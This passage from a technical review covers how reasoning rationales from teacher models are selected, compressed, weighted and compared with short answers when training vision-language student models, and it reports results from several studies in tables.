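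More data of any kind seems to help. In three separate experiments, the researchers started with one eighth of ViRL and increased the number of images, questions per image or rationales per question by up to eight times. Accuracy improved for both students in all three.

For the finished dataset, the teacher model generated 16 rationales for each of ViRL's 39,000 questions, and about 400,000 of them ended in the labeled answer. As usual when the teacher isn't given the answer, easy questions contribute more of these correct rationales than hard ones.

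The teacher also generated 14 new questions for each image. These have no labels, so the researchers generated four rationales per question and kept those whose answer appeared at least three times. This filter removes erratic mistakes but not consistent ones. If all four rationales left out the tea on the food chart, they would all give the answer 13 and enter the dataset.

With captions and about a million text-only problems, HoneyBee has 2.5 million records but only 28,000 different images. The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 38.8% on the five tests after training on filtered ViRL, 41.9% with text-only problems added, and 44.3% after training on all of HoneyBee. Accuracy was still rising at the full dataset size.

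### Length and difficulty

Multimodal rationales tend to be shorter than text-only ones, and their questions tend to be easier. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, compare Vision-R1, a set of rationales for questions with images, with DeepMath, a text-only mathematics set. Vision-R1 traces average 821.5 tokens, with a pass rate of 96.0%, while DeepMath traces average 8,207.8 tokens, with a pass rate of 75.0%. The researchers conclude that the multimodal data requires much less reasoning. They don't say which model the pass rates refer to, so the rates are only a rough guide to the difference in difficulty.

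In the HoneyBee experiments, selecting for longer rationales lowered accuracy, and so did selecting for harder questions. For the balanced set, a language model sorted about 49,000 examples into six levels of difficulty, and the researchers kept up to 3,500 from each, or about 18,000 in all. This discarded most of the data, mainly the easy questions, where the teacher's rationales are most reliable. The tests also stopped each response at 2,048 tokens, which could have cut off student models that had learned to write at length.

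Long traces contain material that a student model does not need, at least in text-only training. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept the beginning and end of each trace and removed the middle, which often consists of repeated checks and abandoned approaches. This removed about 20% of the tokens overall.

| Student | Full traces | Middle removed | Beginning only | End only |
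|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% |

The gains are small, and for the largest model most of the improvement comes from AIME24, a test with only 30 problems, but the pattern is the same for all three students. It may not carry over to images. The middle of the food chart rationale is the list of foods, the only part that requires reading the chart. A student trained without it would see a plan to count the bars followed by the number 14.

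Compression is meant to shorten the text without dropping the evidence. The Dense Reasoning Trace (DRT) format lists what is visible in the image, then the formulas or background facts needed, then the reasoning in short phrases joined by arrows. Xu, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rewrite 200,000 rationales from the Vision-R1 data in this format. They also made two sets of concise prose, one as short as the DRT version and one about 20% longer that kept the same content. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on each set and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the student's average accuracy on five tests and average response length.

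| Training rationales | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original long traces | 63.7%, 1,234 tokens | 66.1%, 626 tokens |
| Concise prose, same length as DRT | 60.4%, 151 tokens | 64.5%, 254 tokens |
| Concise prose, same content as DRT | 60.7%, 199 tokens | 64.9%, 244 tokens |
| DRT | 61.7%, 163 tokens | 67.2%, 207 tokens |

After fine-tuning alone, the DRT student was 2.0 points less accurate than the one trained on the original traces, and its responses were less than a seventh as long. Accuracy barely changed on MathVista but fell from 53.2% to 47.2% on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about images. According to GPT-5.1's analysis of the responses, the DRT student left out steps on difficult problems and made more unsupported claims.

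Reinforcement learning then raised the DRT student's accuracy to 67.2%, 1.3 points above the original Qwen model (65.9%), while using less than a fifth of the tokens. The student earned credit for reproducing the verified steps and lost some of that credit for unsupported claims. When the reward covered only format and correct answers, accuracy reached 64.5%. The compressed rationales were not enough by themselves, and most of the final improvement depended on the later training.

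The DRT format also did better than concise prose, by at least 1.0 point after fine-tuning and 2.3 after reinforcement learning. Keeping observations separate from deductions may help by making it harder to present an assumption as an observation. But the reinforcement learning runs were not identical, because only the DRT student received a reward for following its format. Longer reasoning still has an advantage when token use doesn't matter. A version of the Qwen model that reasons at length averaged 72.2% on the same tests, using about twelve times as many tokens as the DRT student.

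## How a rationale enters training

After a rationale passes selection, developers usually train the student to write all of it and then the answer, with every token weighted equally. This is the simplest method, but they can also weight tokens differently, put the answer first, mix in records without rationales, or replace the written steps with internal ones.

### The answer's share of the loss

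Supervised fine-tuning raises the summed log-probability of the response tokens. The loss it minimises is the same sum with its sign reversed:

L = −Σ_t log p(c_t | I, Q, c₁, …, c_{t−1}).

The less the student expects a token, the more that token adds to this sum, and a token predicted with near certainty adds almost nothing. With 100 rationale tokens before a two-token answer, the answer supplies 2 of 102 terms, or about 2%. Weighting each answer token by 50 would give the answer and the rationale equal weight, since 2 × 50 = 100. For a rationale of MMFineReason's median length, 2,038 tokens, the answer's share is about 0.1%, and the weight would have to be 1,019.

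Equal weighting is still a sensible default. According to *VCORE* (2025), it gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which training should move the parameters to imitate the teacher's text. But the model also learns to imitate the teacher's mistakes. If a rationale for the food chart wrongly lists "oats", that word has the same weight as "tea".

Tokens also contribute unequally to learning, even when each adds one term to the loss. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows from the derivative of the loss that training raises the correct token's score with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the student assigns to that token. If a student gives "tea" a probability of 0.3 and the final "14" a probability of 0.99, because it can copy the number from the end of the list, the force is 0.7 on "tea" and 0.01 on "14". Even a weight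 of 50 on "14" raises its force only to 0.5. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that, in traces from two text-only models, a minority of high-loss tokens provides the main training signal. These are mostly words that mark a turn in the reasoning, while routine calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" contribute little.

A low loss on the answer can also be misleading, because during training the student predicts the final "14" from the teacher's complete list of foods. In use, it has to predict the answer from its own list, which may be missing a food.

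### Moving weight to the answer during training

Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, treat the reasoning and the answer as separate segments. They average the loss within each one, so that length no longer matters, and then add the two averages:

L = w_t · L_think + w_a · L_answer.

The loss is averaged separately over the rationale and the answer, so with 100 rationale tokens and 2 answer tokens, each answer token starts with 50 times the weight of a rationale token. The answer weight w_a stays at 1.0, while the reasoning weight w_t falls from 1.0 to 0.5 along a cosine curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. By then, each answer token has 100 times the weight of a rationale token. This schedule is meant to teach the student model to lay out its reasoning first, then shift the emphasis to getting the answer right. The marker that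 closes the reasoning counts as part of the answer, which puts extra weight on ending the reasoning.

The researchers trained three models on the science and diagram questions from the Vision-R1 data, and in some runs they then applied reinforcement learning (RL). They tested the models on ScienceQA and on IconQA, a set of questions about simple diagrams.

| Student and test | Before training | Equal weights | Scheduled weights | Equal weights, then RL | Scheduled weights, then RL |
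|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, ScienceQA | 72.6% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, IconQA | 37.4% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, ScienceQA | 77.7% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, IconQA | 36.7% | 64.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScienceQA | 80.6% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, IconQA | 69.0% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 74.3% | 75.6% |

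Scheduled weighting helped in all six cases, by an average of 0.9 points after fine-tuning and 1.7 after reinforcement learning. The paper's headline gains of 3% and 5% are relative, while the largest absolute gains are 2.4 and 3.5 points. With 2,017 ScienceQA test questions, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.8 points. Several of the individual differences could therefore be due to chance, but their consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. In five of the six cases, scheduled fine-tuning alone did at least as well as equal weighting followed by reinforcement learning, in about a seventh of the training time.

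Some of the schedule's benefit comes from more responses reaching an answer. After training with equal weights, LLaVA failed to reach an answer on 4.8% of ScienceQA questions, and the schedule cut this to 2.8%. That 2.0-point drop could account for most of the 2.4-point gain in accuracy. On IconQA, the share of LLaVA's responses without an answer fell by 2.2 points, more than accuracy rose.

The schedule also seems to link the answer more closely to the reasoning. When asked whether half of the planets are made mainly of gas, the Qwen model trained with equal weights correctly found two out of eight in a table, but then wrote "4/8 = 50%" and answered "true". The model trained with the schedule found the same two and answered "false".

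The schedule itself adds little accuracy before reinforcement learning. When Perek and colleagues kept both weights at 1.0 throughout, Qwen scored 85.2% on ScienceQA and 71.6% on IconQA, less than 0.4 points below the scheduled version. After reinforcement learning, the gap grew to about 1.5 points on each test.

### Rationale first or answer first

A rationale can inform the answer only if it comes first. A rationale placed after the answer can still help during training, because training on its tokens adjusts the same parameters that produce the answer. A student model trained this way can also stop once it has answered, so it needs no more compute to run than one trained on short answers.

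The first tests on ScienceQA of whether a model should give its answer or its rationale first favoured answering first, though these are early results from models much weaker than current ones. Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a text-only model, with worked examples in different orders and tested it on 1,000 questions, using captions in place of images. It got 73.6% right when it answered before giving the lecture and explanation, and between 51.5% and 60.6% when some or all of that text came first. The researchers attribute the lower scores to GPT-3 often stopping early or running out of tokens before it reached an answer.

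*Learn to Explain* fine-tuned UnifiedQA, a small language model, to give the answer before the rationale. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with answers alone to 73.3% with explanations and 74.1% with both explanations and lectures. Because the model answered before writing its rationale, the improvement must have come from how training changed its parameters.

While developing Multimodal-CoT, Zhang and colleagues compared the orders in training, using a model with about 200 million parameters. The table also includes their results with separate models for the rationale and the answer.

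| What the system writes | Image features | Accuracy on ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | 81.6% |
| Rationale, then answer | No | 69.3% |
| Answer, then rationale | No | 69.7% |
| Rationale from one model, answer from another | No | 78.6% |
| Answer only | Yes | 82.6% |
| Rationale from one model, answer from another | Yes | 85.3% |

The model scored 12.3 points lower when it reasoned before answering. Every output was under 400 tokens and the limit was 512, so the drop was not caused by running out of space. Of 50 errors examined from the two-model version without image features, 56% involved a rationale with invented facts. In one question about two magnets, the model couldn't see the picture and wrote that two south poles faced each other, so it concluded that the magnets would repel. The picture showed a north pole facing a south pole.

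Invented facts can't be the whole explanation, because the score fell almost as much when the model answered first, and facts invented after an answer can't affect it. Another possible cause is the imbalance in the loss, since in both orders a very small model had to learn a long text in which the answer was only a few tokens. UnifiedQA, which is about the same size, gained 4 points from answer-first training, but it started from a much lower score. The early experiments therefore don't show whether adding a rationale after the answer helps or hurts.

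In the two-stage design, one model receives the question and image features and writes a rationale. A second model, with the same architecture but its own parameters, receives the same inputs plus the rationale and writes only the answer, so its loss is computed only on the answer. Splitting the work alone recovered most of the lost accuracy but left the system 3 points below direct answering. Adding image features closed that gap and corrected 61% of the errors that involved invented facts, including the one about the magnets.

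The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both systems have image features. The two stages add 2.7 points there, and 5.9 points (from 84.6% to 90.5%) in a version with about 700 million parameters. The design works about as well with model-written rationales as with human ones, but it requires training and running two models.

Recent work with small models still often favours putting the answer before the rationale. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on 900 questions about film clips. Rationales placed before the answer made results worse, partly because the model became biased towards the last option. Rationales of one or two sentences placed after the answer produced strong gains. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) also found that rationales worked better after the answer in text-only training.

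*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compared answer-first and reason-first prompts on a task that required choosing among statements about an image. Answering first cut a 7-billion-parameter model's error rate from 9.2% to 5.0% on 500 items, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. The developers believe that reasoning about a wrong statement can draw the model towards it. In a related 8-billion-parameter model, 3.2% of reason-first outputs ended before giving an answer, but excluding them hardly changed the gap between the two prompt orders.

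These results come from small student models, small training sets or prompting alone, and many of the questions need only one or two steps. Long reasoning traces, such as those in SAIL-VL2, put the reasoning before the answer. For the food chart, a student that answers first has to produce "14" in one step, before it counts.

A developer can also train on both orders, rationale first and answer first. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) pairs each answer with one rationale and trains the model on both orders, so later comparisons between them use the same content. The rationales were generated with the answer already given, so even the rationale-first versions contain justifications written for a known answer.

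### One model with two modes

When only some training records include rationales, the model needs a signal for which kind of response to give. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) describes an early text-only method that uses two prefixes with each question, one for the answer and one for the rationale. The total loss is L_label + λ · L_rationale, where the developer sets λ to weight the rationale loss. After training, the model can answer without writing a rationale.

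Current models more often have a thinking switch, a marker that turns written reasoning on or off. Microsoft's open model Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is a well-documented example. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the training data contains reasoning, written between two markers, on subjects such as mathematics and science. The other 80% covers captioning, reading text, locating objects and simple questions, and each response starts with a marker that signals a direct answer.

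They chose a mix because reasoning adds delay, and for captioning or reading text it is often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Training only on rationales would also require a trace for every record and make the model reason about every question. A small share of rationales was enough because they started from a language model that could already reason, so the new data only had to connect that ability to images. They say the 20/80 split may not be optimal for every use.

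Their tests show how well the model chooses between modes. Users can force either mode by supplying its marker.

| Test | Model chooses | Forced direct answer | Forced reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.3% | 76.5% | 82.9% |
| MathVista | 75.2% | 68.7% | 74.1% |
| MathVerse | 44.9% | 43.8% | 53.1% |
| AI2D (school diagrams) | 84.8% | 84.7% | 79.7% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 76.0% | 75.6% | 73.7% |
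| Average of all ten tests | 67.2% | 65.1% | 67.1% |

Letting the model choose whether to reason is about as accurate on average as making it reason every time, so the main benefit is saving time and tokens. On MathVerse, however, the model scores 8.2 points lower when it chooses than when it is forced to reason, which suggests that it often answers geometry questions directly when it shouldn't.

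In a late training stage of SAIL-VL2, rationales make up a smaller share of the records, 10%. The million records include 900,000 direct answers, meant to preserve general abilities, and 100,000 rationales. The model wrote these rationales during an earlier round of reinforcement learning, and *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* says the developers kept only the best ones. But the rationales' share of the loss can be very different from their share of the records. If the rationales averaged 1,000 tokens and the direct answers 10, the rationales would supply 100 million of the 109 million loss terms, or 92%.

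The proportion of each reasoning style in the training data influences which style a model prefers. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) reports an experiment with two styles, one in plain text and one linked to image regions. The model more often chose the style with more training records. Later reinforcement learning weakened this preference but did not remove it. An even split gave the best average accuracy.

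Direct-answer records don't need to come from a separate dataset. GLM-4.5V is trained to leave its reasoning section empty when the user's prompt ends with an off marker, and *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that reusing the final answers from the reasoning records worked better than collecting a special set of direct ones. BlueLM-2.5-3B also has a reasoning switch. To compensate for differences between the two kinds of data, its developers make three passes through the ordinary records and nine through the long rationales (*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, 2025).

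A switch can also fail. In a text-only project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training on both kinds of record in a single pass led the model to produce empty traces when it was supposed to reason. Training on reasoning records first and the mix second reduced empty traces to at most 1.3%, but made the model worse at following instructions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also reports that turning on thinking after fine-tuning did not reliably make the model reason, so its developers inserted the opening marker themselves for tests.

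Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to reason before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B trained with the method in *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) reasoned on 38% of samples and scored better overall than versions trained to reason always or never.

### Why more teacher steps can first make reasoning worse

In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of rationales from the effects of model size and earlier training. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, November 2026) avoids this problem by studying a setting without words or images that is simple enough to solve mathematically. Each task gives the model L noisy examples of a linear rule, and the model has to find the rule's D unknown numbers.

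The teacher solves each task by gradient descent, starting with an estimate of all zeros and repeatedly adjusting it to fit the examples better. Its rationale is the list of estimates over K steps. The student is a very simple attention model with a single table of learnable numbers. From the examples and the current estimate, it learns to predict the next estimate. At test time, it repeats this prediction for more steps than the teacher's rationales contained.

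With M training tasks, the amount of useful teaching is

φ = M(K − 1)/D.

The first step of each task doesn't count because the estimate always starts at zero, so that step can't show the student how to use an existing estimate. For very large problems, the student learns the teacher's exact method if φ is greater than both 1 and D/L. With 100 unknowns and only 50 examples per task, M(K − 1) has to exceed 200, which takes just over 200 tasks with two steps each or just over 50 tasks with five. In this setting, longer rationales can substitute for a greater variety of tasks.

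Below that threshold, more teaching can do harm when each task has fewer examples than unknowns. With very little teaching, the student adds nearly the same adjustment at every step regardless of its current estimate, so its error builds up steadily. With somewhat more, it starts to use its current estimate, but incorrectly, so each step magnifies the earlier errors. With more still, the error no longer grows without limit, and eventually the student learns the correct method.

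Suppose the student adds 1 to a running total at each step. If it leaves the previous total unchanged, the total is 50 after 50 steps. If it also multiplies the previous total by 1.1 each time, the total is about 1,164. A correct method shrinks the previous total, and with a factor of 0.9 it would settle near 10. The student that multiplies by 1.1 has learned more about using its earlier work than the one that ignores it, but over a long run it ends up much further from the correct total.

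Takanami and Pehlevan also trained two less restricted attention models, with 32 unknowns, and saw the same pattern in long-run error, which was fairly low, then much higher, then stable. They point to a 2026 language-model study in which performance fell and then recovered during fine-tuning on long rationales. The resemblance is suggestive, but that decline happened during training on one dataset, while the theory compares students trained on different amounts of data.

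The analysis is only a loose guide for image tasks. Its student repeats one operation and can consult all the examples accurately at every step, while a rationale about a chart combines reading, counting and arithmetic. If a model misreads a bar, perfect reasoning in the later steps won't correct the mistake. The HoneyBee experiments found no initial decline when the researchers added rationales, but they didn't test whether students could produce longer reasoning than their training examples contained. A closer test would train a student on charts with up to ten bars, then have it count the bars in a chart with thirty.

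### Reasoning without writing the steps

In latent reasoning, the steps are the model's own internal vectors (lists of numbers), which it feeds back in as input, and only the answer appears as text. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use three such vectors in place of a written rationale.

The training data still needs written rationales. The researchers divide each one into three parts, one per vector, and add a small language model as a helper during training. The first loss trains the helper to write the next part of the rationale from each vector. The helper also reads the written parts, and the second loss brings its internal state close to the matching vector. The third makes each vector predictable from the one before. The researchers remove the helper at test time. Average accuracy on four of the tests was 74.8% with these three losses and 63.6% without them.

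| Method | Average accuracy, eight tests | Accuracy on MMStar | Time per MMStar question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 69.5% | 58.6% | 0.59 s |
| Written reasoning | 75.7% | 67.1% | 7.71 s |
| Three latent steps | 79.1% | 68.9% | 0.76 s |

The gain in speed is convincing, because the model produces three vectors instead of about 142 tokens. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because much of it comes from ChartQA, where the written-reasoning baseline looks too low. Hu and colleagues report 65.1% on ChartQA for written reasoning and 74.7% for latent steps, but Aneja and colleagues measured 83.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the model that CoLT starts from. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the discrepancy. Without ChartQA and TextVQA, the two tests with the largest gains, latent steps beat written reasoning by an average of 1.8 points.

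Readers also can't check latent steps. The helper can turn the vectors back into text, and in two published examples the text is a sensible solution. But the helper learned to produce text that resembles the teacher's rationales, so a fluent reconstruction is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

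## Training on rationales compared with training on short answers

Rationales cost more to produce and train on than short answers, so they are worth using only if they improve the student model. The direct test is to train one copy of the student on rationales and another on short answers, then compare them. In most such tests, rationales work better when the student reasons before answering, but in some, short answers work better or there is no difference.

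### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both training sets need the same images, questions and final answers, so that the rationale is the only difference between them. An answer-match filter removes mostly hard questions from the rationale set, so researchers need to remove the same questions from the short-answer set. The two student models should also start from the same checkpoint and train with the same settings, ideally several times with different random seeds.

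Training compute is harder to equalise. Suppose an image and its question take up 1,000 tokens and the short answer takes up two. Adding a 100-token rationale makes the record 10% longer, while adding one of 2,910 tokens, the average length in MMFineReason, makes it almost four times as long. If researchers match the number of records, the student trained on rationales uses more compute. If they match tokens, the student trained on short answers must repeat its records more often or train on additional questions. Matching records suits a developer with a fixed set of labelled questions, while matching tokens suits one with a fixed computing budget.

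The comparison also depends on whether each student answers directly or reasons first at test time, so a complete test has four scores. When both students answer directly, any difference comes from how training changed their parameters. When each uses the mode it was trained in, the difference shows what a user would gain, but it includes the benefit of writing more text before answering. Having both reason first is the least fair comparison, because one of them has had little training in it.

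### Four copies of one student

Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024, using their 193,000 GPT-4o rationales and the matching short answers. They trained four copies of LLaVA-NeXT-8B for one pass each. The first copy received only 450 examples of each format and 2,000 general records. The other three received the same general records and enough format examples to answer in either mode. In addition, one received all the short answers, one all the rationales, and one both. The table shows average scores on eight tests.

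| Training data | Direct answering | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Format examples only | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Short answers | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| Rationales | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| Both | 72.8 | 74.4 |

Training on short answers raised the student's scores by 5.6 points when it answered directly, but by only 2.9 when it reasoned first. This weakness was clearest on tests that involve calculation. The training set included 26,000 ChartQA questions, yet the student's ChartQA score when it reasoned first rose only from 71.2 to 71.8. On MathVista, it fell from 40.3 to 38.6.

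The benefit of training on rationales depends on how the students answer when tested. The student trained on rationales scores 7.6 points higher than the student trained on short answers if both reason first, and 2.1 points higher if each answers the way it was trained to. If both answer directly, it scores 1.4 points lower. The 2.1-point difference is the most useful for choosing between the two datasets, and most of it comes from two tests.

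| Test | Short answers, direct | Rationales, direct | Rationales, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 73.7 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| MathVista | 43.2 | 41.9 | 49.2 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 45.4 | 45.7 | 49.7 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 78.0 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| ScienceQA | 91.5 | 85.0 | 91.3 |
| A-OKVQA | 86.4 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| AI2D (school diagrams) | 78.8 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 71.9 | 72.1 | 69.9 |

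Models trained on rationales and tested with reasoning score 8.5 points higher on ChartQA and 6.0 points higher on MathVista than models trained on short answers and tested with direct answering. On the other six tests, their average advantage is only 0.4 points.

Reasoning helps less when the answer is a fact to copy from the image. The student trained on both rationales and short answers scored 0.9 to 2.0 points higher on TextVQA, DocVQA and AI2D when it answered directly than when it reasoned first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many questions in these tests only require finding a short fact. They also argue that training on rationales about text-heavy images improves direct answering, because practice at locating information carries over. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from DocVQA, where the gain was 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 on TextVQA and 0.3 on InfoVQA.

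The four training sets weren't perfectly matched. Both sets with rationales contained 16,000 extra visual mathematics examples from the G-LLaVA dataset, which could have inflated the MathVista result. The effect was probably small. In separate runs, adding G-LLaVA rationales to those from another mathematics set raised the MathVista score with reasoning from 43.4 to 44.9, and then adding ChartQA rationales raised it to 50.4. The student therefore seems to have learned more about calculation from working through charts than from the extra geometry. Adding up to 100,000 text-only mathematics problems instead raised the score by at most 1.4 points.

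The student model trained on both rationales and short answers also had most questions twice in its training data. It scored 1.7 points higher on direct answering than the student trained only on short answers, but a second pass through the short answers might have produced some of that gain.

### Paired records in Apertus 1.5

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reported a much larger and better matched test on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5. They made two versions of each eligible training conversation, with the same prompt, images and visible answer, but included a reasoning trace in only one. They kept a trace only if its conclusion agreed with the visible answer, and about a third of the conversations had a trace.

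| Training set | Conversations | Tokens over two passes | Updates to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no traces | 3.48 million | 4.4 billion | 535 |
| Text, with traces | 3.48 million | 10.2 billion | 1,211 |
| Text and multimodal, no traces | 7.40 million | 19.6 billion | 2,352 |
| Text and multimodal, with traces | 7.40 million | 27.5 billion | 3,290 |

Each multimodal version was trained with three random seeds, and each text-only version with one. At test time, the model was either made to start a reasoning trace or blocked from starting one.

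The baseline is the model trained without traces, answering 14 vision tests without reasoning. The model trained with traces scored 3.8 points higher than this baseline on average when it reasoned. When it didn't reason, it scored 2.2 points lower, and it was behind with all three seeds. The table shows its difference from the baseline on each test.

| Vision test | Trace-trained model reasons | Trace-trained model does not reason |
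|---|---|---|
| MMStar | +18.2 | −4.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | +7.8 | −1.2 |
| BLINK | +7.8 | −3.7 |
| ChartQA | +7.4 | −1.9 |
| MMMU | +7.3 | −1.4 |
| ScienceQA | +7.1 | −2.8 |
| RealWorldQA | +5.9 | −4.5 |
| AI2D | +4.5 | −2.6 |
| VisualPuzzles | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| POPE | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| DocVQA | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| OCRBench | −3.5 | +0.2 |
| TextVQA | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| MathVision | −4.1 | −2.7 |

Scores on the three text-reading tests (DocVQA, OCRBench and TextVQA) fell by 2.5 to 4.0 points when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but by at most half a point when it answered directly. Most of the harm on these tests therefore came from writing out the reasoning rather than from the training itself. MMStar, a broad test of visual understanding, strongly affects the average, and without it the gain from reasoning would be 2.7 points.

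Training on traces also raised scores on three text-only mathematics tests by 6.6 to 18.3 points, but the model scored 4.1 points lower on MathVision, whose mathematics problems include images. The gains on text-only problems therefore did not carry over to MathVision, even though the same model improved on charts.

With reasoning on, scores on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and Multi-IF, fell by 14.0 and 12.4 points, mainly because about a quarter of the traces became repetitive and never finished. The score on a third instruction-following test, IFBench, rose by 5.6 points. Across 16 text tests, the average gain was 0.2 points.

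Xu and colleagues left one more text test, MGSM, out of that average because its scores mostly reflected how much the model wrote. MGSM asks for step-by-step answers to school mathematics problems. The model trained on multimodal data without traces usually replied with just a number, and its median answer was four words. The text-only model trained without traces wrote a median of 137 words. Training on short answers to image questions seems to have made the first model terse on text problems too, much as InstructBLIP replied "yes" to a request for a detailed explanation.

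When the training data included reasoning traces, the multimodal model wrote out its steps on MGSM again and scored 69.9%, even with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning off blocks only the marked trace, so the model can still write steps in its visible answer. The "off" scores therefore don't always measure direct answering.

The two multimodal models trained on matched conversations, but the one trained with traces processed 27.5 billion tokens against 19.6 billion and received 40% more updates. The extra training alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, because a general benefit should also have appeared with reasoning off. To rule this out, the researchers could train the model without traces for 2.8 passes instead of two. The test conditions also differed, since the researchers sampled the reasoned answers with some randomness and allowed them up to 32,768 tokens, twice the limit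 for the others.

The two experiments show the same overall pattern despite using very different models and rationale lengths. Training on rationales raised the student's average score when it reasoned before answering (by 2.1 points for Zhang and colleagues and 3.8 for Xu and colleagues) and lowered it when it didn't (by 1.4 and 2.2). The results differ more on individual tests. The next table compares the student trained on rationales, reasoning first, with the student trained on short answers, answering without reasoning.

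| Test | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | +8.5 | +7.4 |
| ScienceQA | −0.2 | +7.1 |
| AI2D | −1.8 | +4.5 |
| DocVQA | +3.2 | −2.5 |
| TextVQA | −2.0 | −4.0 |

Compared with training on short answers, training on rationales clearly improves scores on charts in both experiments and lowers scores on text in photographs in both. On the other three tests, the effect changes direction between experiments. On ScienceQA, the earlier student already scored 91.5 with short answers, which left little room for improvement.

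### Reasoning from engineering papers

In *MechReason*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested rationales in mechanical engineering, where the answer depends on linking several pieces of evidence. They used AI models to extract claims from papers in the field and separate each argument into its starting facts, derivation, conclusion and the results that later confirmed it. The question contains the starting facts, the rationale is the derivation, and the short answer is the conclusion. The researchers left out the confirming results because a student could read the answer from them.

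One question is why a polishing process keeps a steady force when its slurry gets hotter. The answer is that heat thins the slurry while shearing thickens it, and the two effects balance. A model has to combine diagrams of the process with graphs of viscosity and force to work this out.

The training set has 9,994 questions, each with both a short answer and a rationale. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on the short answers and on the rationales, then tested both versions on 2,263 other questions. Another model judged whether their answers had the right meaning.

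| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.35% |
| Short answers | 33.27% |
| Rationales | 36.63% |

Training on rationales raised the student's score by 3.36 points more than training on short answers did. Each score has a sampling error of about one point, so this difference is probably real, but the gain of less than a point from short answers could be due to chance. The student trained on rationales still scored far below GPT-5.5, which reached 62.89% without training on the dataset.

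Accuracy was 10.5 points higher than the untrained model's on questions about how a process would respond to a change in conditions, and 8.4 points higher on questions comparing the performance of designs. It was unchanged on questions about what limits a system, and 0.8 points lower on questions about why results deviate from expectations. Some of these groups are small, and the 10.5-point gain is 14 more correct answers out of 133.

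Wang and colleagues suggest that the questions with little or no gain depend more on finding the right visual evidence, which written derivations do not teach well. Their analysis of the untrained model's mistakes fits this explanation. The model misread the evidence or failed to match it to the question in 45% of the mistakes, and had relevant evidence but connected it wrongly in 37%. Written derivations give direct practice only at connecting evidence.

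### A test that found no benefit

*The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) used much shorter rationales, each a chain of causes and effects joined by arrows. One question about a beach photograph is what a strong wind from the mountains would do to the umbrellas. The chain is "Strong wind → Force on umbrellas → Umbrellas topple or fly away", and the answer is the same explanation written as a sentence.

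GPT-4o wrote the questions, answers and chains. The training set has 45,000 questions. Of these, 30,000 have chains, and the rest ask about what the picture shows. The researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT 13B and MiniGPT-4 13B with the chains and, separately, without them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 10. These are the average scores on the hardest questions, which ask how a scene would differ if something else had happened earlier.

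| Student and task | Before training | Trained with chains | Trained without chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, answer only | 7.94 | 8.08 | 8.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, writing the chain | 7.61 | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| MiniGPT-4, answer only | 6.68 | 7.78 | 7.61 |
| MiniGPT-4, writing the chain | 2.05 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Training on the chains made no significant difference to either student's ability to write chains, and little difference to their answers. Hoang and Hasan conclude that this kind of training can't give a student an ability it lacks.

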